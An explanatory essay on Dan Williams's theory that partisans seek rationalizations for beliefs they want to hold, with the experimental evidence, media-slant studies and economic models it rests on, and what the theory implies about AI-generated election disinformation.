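# Dan Williams on the marketplace of rationalizations and the demand for beliefs

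## Why people want beliefs for reasons other than their truth

The marketplace of rationalizations is a theory about why people hold false or one-sided beliefs, especially in politics. It starts with the audience, whereas many accounts of misinformation start with the people who spread it and treat the audience as their victims. People often want to believe particular things for social and emotional reasons, and pundits and media outlets compete to supply them with justifications. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such justifications at almost no cost, so the theory is also relevant to AI, though it was built around newspapers and cable television.

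Dan Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex and was previously a research fellow at Cambridge. He set out the psychological half of his theory in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021) and the economic half in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022).

### Beliefs as instruments

Economists usually treat beliefs as tools for making decisions. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome of an action a probability (her belief) and a utility (how much she wants it). She multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Beliefs enter this calculation only as probabilities, so they are valuable only for helping her choose well. Williams calls this the instrumentalist model of belief.

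One consequence of the model is easy to check against behaviour: a rational agent never avoids free information. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and can look at a forecast for nothing. Before looking, the best she can do is to pick the action with the higher expected utility. After looking, she can still pick that same action, and if the forecast gives her reason to prefer the other one, she switches and expects to do better. Averaged over all the forecasts she might read, then, looking cannot leave her worse off. (Williams allows a possible exception for information that does nothing except add to uncertainty and chaos.)

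People sometimes avoid information even when it is free. Someone who fears a diagnosis, for example, may put off the test. Williams explains this by saying that people care about their beliefs directly, as well as about the decisions those beliefs inform. Belief-based utility is the benefit a person gets from holding a belief, apart from whether it is true. The idea is older than the term. Adam Smith called self-deceit a "fatal weakness" of mankind.

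Some of this utility is personal. Dwelling on one's flaws or a bleak future hurts, so people avoid thinking about them or become optimistic. A belief can also help someone avoid an unwelcome action, as when an addict denies having a drug problem because admitting the problem would push her to address it. The rest is social and comes from how other people respond to a person's beliefs. Williams bases most of his theory on this social utility.

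### Beliefs formed for an audience

*Socially adaptive belief* proposes that social rewards and punishments influence what people believe. People form some of their beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to react well to them, and others often reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones. People don't notice this social influence as they form their beliefs. *The Social Roots of Irrationality*, a Cardiff University essay on the same idea, says that everyone maintains a "comforting illusion of objectivity" about their own views.

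This bias differs from most others in its cause. People use the heuristics that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous to try to get the right answer with little effort, and they sometimes get it wrong. A person with a socially adaptive belief gains from it whether or not it is right. Wishful thinking is more similar, but it ought to produce cheerful beliefs. Williams (2023) points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that committed partisans often exaggerate the dangers their party promises to fight and the harm their opponents do to them, beliefs that are useful in an argument even though they are unpleasant to hold.

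Williams uses the hypothesis to connect confabulation, positive illusions and identity-protective cognition. In confabulation, people sincerely offer ill-founded explanations of choices whose real causes they cannot observe. Audiences expect reasons, and people who can give them look competent. Positive illusions are inflated views of one's own good qualities. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett had argued that evolution favoured these false beliefs themselves, not merely a system that produces them by accident. A possible social explanation is that people who are convinced of their own merits can more easily convince others. Identity-protective cognition, a term from the legal scholar Dan Kahan, is reasoning that protects a person's place in a group when the group treats a position on some factual question as a sign of membership.

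These cases involve two kinds of social payoff. In one, the believer gains if other people come to share the belief. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers holds that people deceive themselves in their own favour because sincere advocates persuade better, and experiments provide good support for something like this. In bargaining experiments and at debating competitions, researchers have randomly assigned people a side to argue, and the participants' own beliefs moved towards that side. Their earlier opinions cannot explain the shift, because the sides were assigned at random.

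In other cases the believer gains by showing loyalty to a group, whether or not anyone else is persuaded. A claim that outsiders find absurd may even signal loyalty better, since only a committed member would accept the damage to her reputation. Williams describes this signalling account as increasingly influential, though in his 2023 paper he treats signalling as a separate motive that still needs its own predictions and tests.

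Williams argues that people have reason to believe their group's creed rather than just recite it, because pretending takes effort and risks exposure. Pretending would let a person keep both her friends and an accurate picture of the world, but he argues that the accurate picture is often of very little use to her.

In a hypothetical example, a voter's friends all wrongly believe that the economy is thriving under their party. Her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, and the better government would be worth $100,000 to her. If sharing the false belief makes her vote the wrong way, it costs her one cent on average. If she tells her friends that they are wrong, she loses their company, which she values at $2,000. If she hides her view, it costs her $200 on average, made up of $100 worth of effort and a one-in-twenty chance of losing the $2,000 friendships anyway. Sharing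 the false belief therefore costs her far less than disagreeing openly or pretending to agree.

The ranking depends on whose welfare she counts. Suppose she votes for the good of the country, and the better government is worth $100 to each of 50 million people. With $5 billion at stake, the expected cost of her error rises to $500, and pretending to hold the belief becomes better than holding it. The argument is strongest for people who consider only how a political outcome affects them. It fails for beliefs about things a person controls, such as whether her car's brakes work.

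### The rationalization constraint

People can arrive at beliefs they want to hold through motivated reasoning. They seek out and weigh information, usually without noticing, in a way that leads to the conclusion they want. They don't calculate a belief's benefits and then adopt it. Williams observes that no amount of money could get a person to decide that the moon is made of cheese. Even when people engage in motivated reasoning, they must find something that looks to them like a reason for thinking the conclusion true. Williams calls this limit the rationalization constraint.

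Williams relies mainly on a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications. Several kinds of evidence support this. When experimenters make a conclusion attractive, people move towards it, but their prior beliefs limit how far. People flatter themselves much less about traits that can be measured objectively than about vague ones, which almost anyone can define to suit themselves. Some experimental evidence also suggests that voters give up a favoured opinion once the case against it becomes overwhelming.

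The constraint is loose because it requires only a reason that the believer will accept. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has pointed out that people can get by with a superficial check of a justification when they have already settled on the conclusion. Even conspiracy theories routinely meet the requirement, so Williams doubts the explanation common among philosophers, that beliefs by their nature aim at truth. He conjectures that the constraint exists because people have to defend their beliefs in argument with others, and a belief without any presentable support would be a social liability. He does not test this directly, and the rest of his theory does not depend on it.

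Williams uses "rationalization" to mean information made or selected to support a belief that someone wants to hold for reasons other than its truth. Because this definition doesn't specify who produces the rationalization, he can extend his account from individual psychology to a market.

### Two experiments on partisans

If people want certain beliefs, we should expect them to sometimes give up money to protect those beliefs. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) tested this in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court had legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, they asked 202 Americans for their view of it. Each participant was then entered in a draw for $10 and asked to read eight statements arguing for the other side and answer a question about each. Participants could choose to read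 eight statements for their own side instead, but then the prize fell to $7.

Of the 202 people, 127 (63%) took the smaller prize. Supporters of same-sex marriage did so about as often as opponents (64% and 61%), and in a repeat with 245 people, 62% did. This is odd on the instrumentalist model, because even someone who thought the other side's arguments were worthless should have skimmed them and taken the larger prize.

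However, participants gave up only a chance at an extra $3, and nobody told them the odds of winning. The study also had no comparison group of people with no view on the texts they chose between. Frimer and colleagues looked into the reasons in a later study of 236 people. Participants expected that hearing the other side's case would make them angry, take effort, and lead to a quarrel with the speaker. These answers fit a wish to avoid an unpleasant experience at least as well as a wish to keep a belief.

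Williams's other example is a study of what happens when people do encounter an unwelcome fact. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, respondents read one of five articles. The control article was about birdwatching, and the other four covered Donald Trump's convention speech, which suggested that crime was rising. One of these covered only the speech, and a second added a fact-check citing FBI figures that showed a long decline in crime. A third also included a denial by Trump's campaign chairman, and the fourth added his charge that the FBI had political motives. The second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, tested a correction of Trump's claims about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio.

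The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, even when the campaign chairman's attack followed. But they had no measurable effect on attitudes towards Trump. Williams infers that partisans often use such claims to justify a conclusion they have already reached, since people who had relied on the claim should have liked Trump less once they stopped believing it. This inference is weaker than it seems, because a voter with a dozen reasons for backing Trump can drop one and sensibly keep supporting him, and a voter who already expected politicians to exaggerate has learned little about Trump.

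### Do partisans reason from motive?

Critics of the theory agree that party loyalty shapes belief, but they dispute that it does so through people's desires. Much of what looks like bias could come from differences in whom people trust. Suppose two voters each think a claim about the economy is as likely to be true as false, and both read a newspaper report that it is true. One thinks the paper gets such things right nine times in ten, and the other thinks it is right only half the time. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the first voter should now be 90% confident in the claim and the second should stay at 50%. Their beliefs now differ even though neither wanted a particular answer. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) extends this reasoning to party loyalty, arguing that people who are trying to get things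 right may believe fellow partisans because they infer that those partisans are more likely to be right.

Others blame a general confirmation bias, a preference for whatever agrees with the views one already holds, on any subject. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people fall for partisan fake news mostly because they do not stop to think.

Williams argues against confirmation bias as an explanation by distinguishing beliefs that people merely hold from beliefs that they want to hold. Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversals on trade and foreign policy under Trump, so they cannot have been very attached to the old positions. Meanwhile, right-wing media kept supplying reasons why Democrats were a threat and Republicans deserved power. On his reading, partisans seek support for the beliefs that serve their group and let the others go. The distinction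 is useful, but the example does not establish his explanation, because voters who simply trusted their party would also have followed it on trade. He also argued in 2022 that a general confirmation bias could hardly explain the prize-draw result. Yet Frimer and colleagues found the same preference for like-minded company when they asked about Coke and Pepsi, or aisle and window seats, which are unrelated to party loyalty.

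By 2023 Williams had conceded much of the critics' case. Most experiments in the field give partisans otherwise identical information in two versions, one that favours their party and one that embarrasses it. A meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 of these experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, and found bias among both Democrats and Republicans. But changing which party the information favours also changes how well it fits what participants already believe, and a sensible person is warier of surprising claims.

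The same problem affects Kahan's best-known result, that people who can read a table of numbers about a skin cream do worse when identical numbers challenge their views on gun control. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* restates his broader claim that politically motivated reasoning is a major cause of polarization over facts. He supports this claim with the finding that the most numerate people are the most polarized. *Reasoning about climate change* cites correlational work in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers controlled for prior beliefs. Williams wrote that the evidence base "appears to be weak".

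Williams replies with a more specific theory, that people who join a political coalition take on its interests and become its press secretaries without noticing. A good press secretary seldom lies outright. She concedes what she must and interprets it as favorably as she can, and Williams finds that partisans do the same. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found the weapons. When an economy is so bad that everyone admits it, partisans disagree about whom to blame. Williams argues that trust and inattention can explain why the two camps differ, but do not predict that each camp's errors will so regularly favor its own side. One could answer that partisans get the favorable version from sources they trust,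 but he then asks why people who are otherwise careful about whom to believe would trust such plainly biased sources.

Williams admits in a footnote that the theory does not easily explain why people gave up prize money to avoid hearing the other side, since an advocate ought to want to know what opponents are saying. He suggests that they may have been signalling loyalty, or that the avoidance is a by-product of the feelings that normally steer partisans towards useful arguments.

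Better experiments have since strengthened the case that motive plays some part. Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids the problem of prior beliefs by asking each person for a median guess, the figure she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. She then sees a message saying that the answer is higher or lower than her guess, and judges whether it came from a reliable source or a false one. Both messages are equally plausible given her median, so a Bayesian would find them equally credible. If she finds the one that suits her party more credible, motive is affecting her judgment, provided that she stated her real median. Williams considers the results compelling evidence for partisan motivated reasoning.

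Tyler Hubeny and colleagues removed differences in background knowledge between groups by assigning people to them at random. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* recounts, they gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and then placed them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They accepted claims that favoured their team more readily than claims that did not. Because the teams were random, differences in what their members had read cannot explain this result. The experiment shows that membership of an arbitrary team can be enough to create a motive, but not how much of the disagreement between real parties comes from motive and how much from what their members have read.

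Motivated reasoning also has limits in real politics. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) compared answers to a nationally representative British survey from before and after the unexpected release of a video about Partygate, the scandal over government gatherings during Covid lockdowns. Even the governing party's own supporters rated its performance lower after the video came out, whereas supporters in the fact-check experiments accepted the correction but kept their opinion of the man. Williams can say that the video left partisans without a usable excuse, which is consistent with the rationalization constraint, but he gives no rule for predicting when excuses will run out. Onishi proposes that this happens when there is clear evidence of severe misconduct and no doubt about which party was responsible.

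## How a market for rationalizations works

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, Williams argues that when many people want the same belief, others can profit by supplying reasons for it. He builds this argument on the difference between personal and widely shared wishes. A person who wants to believe that she has no drug problem must usually find her own excuses, but someone who wants to believe that the other party is ruining the country shares that wish with millions of people and can find arguments for it on television. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning have mostly looked at how individuals persuade themselves. Williams points out that partisans also rely on arguments they did not devise, much as most people eat food they did not grow. He calls the result a rationalization market, a social structure in which producers compete to justify widely desired beliefs in return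 for money, attention or status.

Williams credits two forerunners. Dan Kahan had described "opportunistic misinformers" who serve a public that wants to hold beliefs tied to its identity, though he did not write of a market. Hugo Mercier had written of a "market for justifications", which he thought arises when people expect others to find fault with their decisions. Williams adds an analysis of the market's consumers and producers, the good they trade, the means of payment and the price. His main example is American political media.

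### Buyers and sellers

The demand comes mostly from people's attachment to groups. Members want beliefs that justify the group or show their loyalty to it. Nations and religions create this demand too, but it is especially strong in party politics, because a rival coalition is always attacking what the members believe. Williams allows that a market can occasionally form around a single customer, such as a dictator who rewards flattery so well that many people work at supplying it.

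Fox News catered to conservatives from its start in the 1990s. Between 2000 and 2004 its regular audience grew by about half, while the audiences of the other cable news channels did not grow. In 2006 MSNBC replaced its centrist programming with consistently liberal programming. In Williams's terms, each channel found a large group of viewers who wanted to hold similar beliefs, and it specialized in justifying those beliefs.

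Neither channel could advertise its product as rationalization, because viewers who think of themselves as objective need a source that looks impartial. Fox presents its coverage as objective, and its mostly Republican audience trusts it. The presenters may well be sincere. Williams's argument requires only that producers earn more when their information suits what the audience wants to believe.

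This competition rewards a lawyer's skills. Williams cites Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which found that accurate forecasters tend to be self-critical and willing to change their minds. Political media often reward certainty instead, and the pundits who succeed there have on average forecast events no better than chance.

### Mostly true, but selective

Because of the rationalization constraint, people cannot use a claim they know to be false as a rationalization, however flattering it is. Producers can sell false claims if their customers don't realize they are false, but skilled producers rarely need to.

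A news story can be slanted, or biased through selection, emphasis and framing, without containing a false statement. The economists Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) illustrate this in *The Market for News* with an imaginary rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes an economist who blames the administration, and leaves out the earlier rate. Another announces a turnaround, describes the rise as just 0.2%, quotes an optimistic stock-market strategist, and leaves out the current rate.

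Real newspapers do something similar. Williams cites Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder, who found that papers with Democratic audiences gave more coverage to scandals involving Republican politicians, and papers with Republican audiences did the reverse. He argues that people can follow such news closely and end up worse informed. For example, the federal deficit more than halved during Bill Clinton's first term, yet moderately well-informed Republicans were more wrong about it than Republicans who knew least about politics.

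Outright falsehoods sell better when the audience distrusts the people who would expose them. Williams cites research which found that right-wing American media were much more prone to falsehood than other American media in the decade before he wrote. In the same years, many Republicans lost trust in fact-checkers, scientists and universities, and those media encouraged this distrust. The radio host Rush Limbaugh called government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit". An argument for ignoring critics is itself a rationalization, and an audience that accepts it will then accept weaker ones.

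Williams made this argument for a wider audience in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding of why people believe and act on bad information* (2022), a short article for the London School of Economics (LSE). Strictly false stories make up a small part of what most people read and watch, and people are fairly wary of being deceived, yet many of them are badly misinformed. Williams attributes this to the much larger supply of material that producers have selected to suit an audience. He therefore treats misinformation as a symptom of what audiences want. If someone removed the false stories, people who had wanted them could find true but one-sided ones that served nearly as well. This applies only to people who already wanted such a story before they saw it, since a false story can also mislead someone who had no stake in the matter.

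### Payment and price

Rationalizations are hard to sell because any number of people can use the same argument, it is difficult to keep it from people who have not paid, and nobody can judge its quality before hearing it. Governments therefore sometimes fund them, for example by paying for research that makes the nation look good. Private producers deal with these problems by building a reputation. A viewer who knows what Fox usually offers does not need to assess each programme in advance, so the channel can sell her attention to advertisers. A newspaper with a similar reputation can sell subscriptions.

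Many people also make partisan posts and videos unpaid. Williams argues that they do it partly for prestige, the admiration and deference that people freely give to someone with something useful to offer. Likes and follower counts make this prestige visible.

Williams uses the word "price" for whatever producers receive in exchange, whether money, attention or admiration, and he argues that it rises when a cherished belief comes under threat. If historians publish new evidence of a country's past crimes, for example, patriotic readers want a rebuttal more than before, so anyone who can write a convincing one receives more for it. That attracts other writers until supply catches up with demand. Williams argues that the price need not fall towards zero even though rebuttals can be copied for free, because good justifications, like good legal defences, are difficult to produce, and a reputation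 for producing them takes effort to build.

The price is the least developed part of the theory. Williams offers no common unit for measuring subscriptions and admiration, and no way to measure a threat apart from the demand it is supposed to raise. His evidence is a broad trend in the United States over fifty years, in which voters sorted themselves into two more hostile parties and the media became more partisan. But cable television and the internet also multiplied outlets in that period, and in 1987 the federal government dropped the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that had restrained partisan broadcasting. Williams thinks these changes let producers meet a growing demand, but they would equally have let producers create that demand.

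### Propaganda, bias and networks

Williams compares his account with three others. One blames propagandists, such as an industry that steers research to create doubt about its products. If propagandists were the main cause, stopping them should do a great deal of good, but in a rationalization market, competitors would take over their customers.

A second account explains people's beliefs by their individual biases. Williams agrees that people's motives shape their reasoning, but he adds that they can also use justifications that other people have devised. A viewer with little time or skill can therefore get a polished defence of her opinions.

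The remaining account is about social networks. People who agree talk mostly among themselves, and they take a claim as confirmed when they hear it from several friends, even if all the friends got it from one source. Williams adds an explanation of why people keep producing the claims that spread through these networks.

Williams presents his framework as distinct from these accounts but able to use insights from each. This breadth makes it harder to test, because a propagandist who succeeds by telling people what they want to hear is evidence for both the propaganda account and the market account.

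### A model of slanted news

Williams's article contains no mathematics. For a formal treatment he points to the model in *The Market for News*, in which readers dislike slant but also dislike news that contradicts them. A reader has a belief *b* about something measurable, such as the state of the economy. A newspaper receives data *d*, adds a slant *s*, and reports the news *n* = *d* + *s*. If the reader buys the paper, her utility is

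*U* = *ū* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *ū* is the basic value of reading the news and *P* is the price of the paper. The number χ measures how much she dislikes slant, and φ measures how much she dislikes news that is far from her belief. A newspaper with no competitors can charge her whatever the news is worth to her, so it chooses the slant that gives her the most utility. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives

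*s*\* = φ(*b* − *d*) / (φ + χ)

When φ is zero, the reader wants only information, as the instrumentalist model assumes, and the newspaper does not slant its reporting.

Suppose φ and χ both equal 1, the data show a flat economy (*d* = 0), and the reader believes it is growing (*b* = 1). The best slant is then 0.5, so the newspaper reports growth of 0.5. Her total loss is 0.5, with 0.25 from the slant and 0.25 from the remaining disagreement with her belief. Her loss would be 1 if the newspaper reported the data without slant or matched her belief exactly.

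Competition does not fix this. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that if all readers share the same belief, a second newspaper slants just as the first does and only the price falls. If readers' beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, and they value news enough that everyone buys a paper, a single newspaper aims at the middle and reports the flat economy as flat. Two newspapers instead slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, so they report −0.75 and 0.75. Even the most optimistic reader would have preferred a report of 0.5. The papers go this far because readers are less willing to switch between very different papers, which lets both charge more. Each can charge 3, compared with 2 if they had aimed at −1 and 1. A conscientious reader who buys both can get the whole story, since each paper prints the facts that the other omits.

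Mullainathan and Shleifer suggested that a partisan newcomer could push a moderate outlet towards the opposite side. A year later, MSNBC moved left in a market that Fox led. In their model, the moderate outlet shifts even if nobody's beliefs have changed, so more partisan television is weak evidence that viewers had come to want more of it.

Williams finds two faults in such models. They assume the general confirmation bias that he rejects as an explanation of partisan belief, and they treat demand as fixed, whereas he expects it to rise and fall with opponents' attacks. He sees no reason why later models could not correct both faults. One way would be to let φ vary, so that it is zero for beliefs a person is happy to revise and increases when a belief she values is attacked.

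### Audiences and owners

If audiences drive slant, a newspaper's politics should follow its readers more closely than its owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested this by comparing the language of American newspapers with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other, then scored the news coverage of more than 400 daily papers by how closely it resembled each party's speech.

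Newspapers with a more Republican vocabulary sold better in more Republican postal districts, even within a single city's market. The average newspaper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from that slant would lose about 18% of its circulation, though the estimate is imprecise. Within states, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 22% looks low partly because the measure of slant is noisy. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's rough benchmark, measurement error accounts for 63% of the variation between newspapers.

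Readers might have taken their politics from the paper. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance between 1972 and 1998 to predict how each area would vote, because attendance is closely related to voting and a newspaper is unlikely to change attendance. With this measure, the link between readers' politics and the paper's slant was about as large as before.

This is good evidence that local newspapers cater to their readers. It is weaker evidence for rationalization, because readers who simply trusted like-minded journalists would buy the same papers. Williams acknowledges that possibility. The study also covers local dailies, few of which had a competitor in the same city, so it cannot show how much freedom the owner of a national cable channel has to choose its slant. It also doesn't show that slant has no effect on readers' beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro say they did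 the study partly because earlier research had found that news coverage affects politics.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested how a change in supply affects beliefs. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox viewers and recruited 763 who were willing to watch another channel. These were mostly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week, as Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. The researchers chose about 40% of them at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks in September 2020. They used regular quizzes to check that this group was watching, and the group averaged 5.8 hours a week.

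CNN concentrated on Covid and Trump's failures in handling it, while Fox gave far more time to racial protests and the risk of fraud in postal voting. Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers were less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by post. They rated Trump slightly lower, by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", the researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They were also less likely to think that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of CNN did not improve, their views on policing and climate change hardly changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

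Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel leaves out news that would embarrass its own side. They also found it at CNN, which gave little attention to the agreements that Trump's government had helped broker between Israel and two Arab states.

Williams expects partisans to want beliefs about their opponents like the charge that Democrats were stealing an election, but a month of different television weakened that belief. Viewers evidently cannot always find the justification they need once their usual supplier is replaced. That is compatible with the rationalization constraint, but it also means that producers have real power over what their audiences believe. The experiment may overstate that power among partisans in general, because everyone in it had agreed in advance to watch another channel. But Truth or Fiction pointed out that the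 researchers never told the paid group to stop watching Fox, so a complete switch might have had a larger effect.

Two months later, most of the paid viewers had returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Kalla's explanation, reported in a Columbia Journalism Review article, was that people want to watch the side that makes them feel good. Its writer, who had resigned from MSNBC in 2020, recalled a senior producer there saying of the channel's viewers, "They come to us for comfort."

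The viewers could also have returned out of habit. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue from viewing records and surveys that partisan channels' nonpolitical attractions draw in people who do not fully share their slant, and that these people then form a habit of watching. They receive rationalizations they did not come for. The committed audience is also a minority, though a large one. Lempinen (2023) reports that one in five registered Republicans watched at least eight hours of Fox a month, and about 15% of Democrats watched a similar amount of MSNBC and CNN.

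Williams had already accepted in 2022 that partisan media and their audiences probably influence each other. Partisan media serve existing loyalties and also inflame them, and he notes that stirring up division can be a business strategy because it creates customers. He still thinks that demand mostly came first. He argues that owners and elites with political aims exist everywhere, yet partisan media are much less common in countries where voters are not polarized, and were less common in the United States when voters there were not polarized. The American comparison is hard to interpret, since mid-twentieth-century viewers had only a handful of channels to choose from. Williams calls his article "both verbal and speculative" and leaves it to later research to apply its framework rigorously.

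## What the theory implies about AI-generated disinformation

Many people expect AI to flood the public with misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (such content spread to deceive). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,500 experts and policymakers for its 2024 *Global Risks Report*, and they ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk over the next two years.

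One fear is that deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI, might fool voters or lead them to distrust genuine recordings. Another is that propagandists might use AI to write unusually persuasive arguments, tailor messages to individuals, and run automated accounts instead of paying staff.

Williams argued in an early 2024 essay that AI-based disinformation is probably not a major threat to democracy. He limits this claim to Western democracies, and much of his argument relies on competition between media outlets there.

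### Four premises

Williams denies that online disinformation is the root of the problems people blame on it, such as support for populists and distrust of public health advice. He finds no systematic evidence that false beliefs are more common than they used to be. Most people who follow the news get it from mainstream media and see little disinformation. The minority who see a lot of it tend to have extreme or conspiratorial views already, and they seek it out because they distrust established institutions.

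He also argues that political persuasion is very hard. People discount claims that conflict with their existing views, ignore sources they distrust, and mostly choose what they read. Even successful deception may not last. In his example, a man called Bob posts on Twitter that the Pope has endorsed Trump. Someone who trusts Bob may believe it briefly, but when the BBC does not confirm the story, they stop believing it and stop trusting Bob.

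Williams's next premise is that media are competitive and driven by demand. The median YouTube video, for example, has forty views and no likes or comments. A propagandist who can generate unlimited text must still win an audience away from established outlets, which have a strong incentive to expose a rival's fabrications. Williams accepts that such exposure matters little to people who despise the mainstream media, but he thinks existing producers already serve that audience well.

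Finally, he expects governments, large companies and mainstream media to have more powerful AI than their opponents. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to defend Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen but readily debunked it. Williams therefore takes seriously the opposite danger, that established institutions will use AI to drown out dissent.

Only the premise about competition depends heavily on the theory of rationalization markets. The theory also helps explain why a minority seeks out disinformation, but the finding that most people see little of it comes from measurements of what they read and watch. The premise about stronger AI concerns who controls the technology, and its truth doesn't depend on what audiences want.

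Experiments support the premise about persuasion. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of generative AI and elections, cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. These experiments measure the effect of adding messages to an already crowded campaign, which is a fair comparison for AI content from unfamiliar sources. They are a poorer guide to the influence of a source people follow regularly. When researchers paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, some of the viewers' beliefs changed within a month.

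Williams's theory also suggests that better rationalizations could make partisans more confident and harder to argue with, even if nobody's vote changed. These experiments do not address that possibility.

### Cheap arguments and scarce trust

The 2022 article is about human pundits and media outlets, so any implications for AI are inferences from it. According to the article, rationalizations stay valuable because good arguments and a good reputation are both hard to produce. AI makes good arguments easier to produce but does not directly give anyone a good reputation.

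Simon and Altay write that generative AI can improve content but "can hardly be used to increase the perceived trustworthiness of the source". A poor-quality video from an old smartphone has more impact when the BBC shares it than a sharp video from an ordinary account, because viewers trust the BBC to have authenticated it.

Suppose a newcomer publishes 100 partisan articles a year at $500 each, and spends another $50,000 a year winning readers' trust. If each reader brings in $2 a year in advertising revenue, she needs 50,000 readers to cover her costs of $100,000. If AI cuts the cost of each article to $1, her total falls to $50,100 and she needs 25,050 readers. Even if the articles were free, she would still need 25,000. Some groups that were too small to support a pundit can now have one, but the cost of earning trust still keeps many newcomers out. Established outlets also save on writing,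 and they already have readers who trust them.

The effect of AI-generated disinformation depends on how scarce good rationalizations already were. Simon and Altay argue that extra misinformation can have an effect only if demand is unmet or supply is limited, and they see little sign of either. The internet is full of false content that nobody reads, and a genuine photograph taken out of context is often good enough for someone who likes the story it supports. Williams agrees with them in his 2024 essay, but this is hard to reconcile with his earlier article. If good justifications really are hard to produce, there should be demand for competent ones that AI can produce easily.

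One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that crude falsehoods are plentiful but polished arguments are not. AI would then make the most difference to slanted commentary that contains few false statements. Studies of deepfakes and fake news would mostly miss this commentary, although Williams thinks it misleads far more people than outright falsehood does.

AI-generated text can also help a propagandist exploit the reputation of established news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories, some of which legitimate outlets published. The operatives still needed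 outlets with a reputation, as the market model would predict, but deceiving an editor takes much less time than earning readers' trust.

Impersonation is a more direct route. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts that before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, up to 20,000 voters received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraging them from voting. The caller didn't have to build trust in a new source, but the trick works only until people learn that the voice is fake.

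### Readers' objections

One of several readers who objected to the 2024 essay in online comments argued that its premise about competition applies mainly to mainstream media. The reader estimated that people get news from social media about two-thirds as much as from news websites and apps, and argued that someone who "saw it on Facebook" has not chosen the source for its reputation. Williams replied that people greatly overestimate how much others inform themselves through social media. His reply doesn't address whether reputation protects people who see news in a feed rather than choosing its source.

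The same reader doubted that stronger AI in establishment hands would help. Propaganda from one side does not simply cancel propaganda from the other, especially if people mostly see content they agree with. Abundant arguments for vaccines will not persuade someone who reads only arguments against them. Williams answered that he had never called establishment propaganda good, and that he meant to correct the assumption that AI benefits only disinformation campaigns. In clarifying his position, he effectively conceded that stronger establishment AI offers limited reassurance about people who avoid establishment sources.

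The reader also complained that the essay gives reasons to lean in one direction without showing how far. Williams called this "a fair point" about an essay he had written as a hobby, but objected to a double standard, since many alarming claims about AI come with even less evidence.

Another commenter questioned the measurements behind the first premise. Researchers often study a single platform and count links to a list of unreliable websites, which misses falsehoods that people write in their own words or put in images. A third suggested that misinformation might be worth tackling even if it made politics only 5% worse, because it could be much easier to fix than poor education or apathy. Williams's argument that disinformation is a small part of the problem does not show how easy it would be to reduce.

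### Elections since the essay

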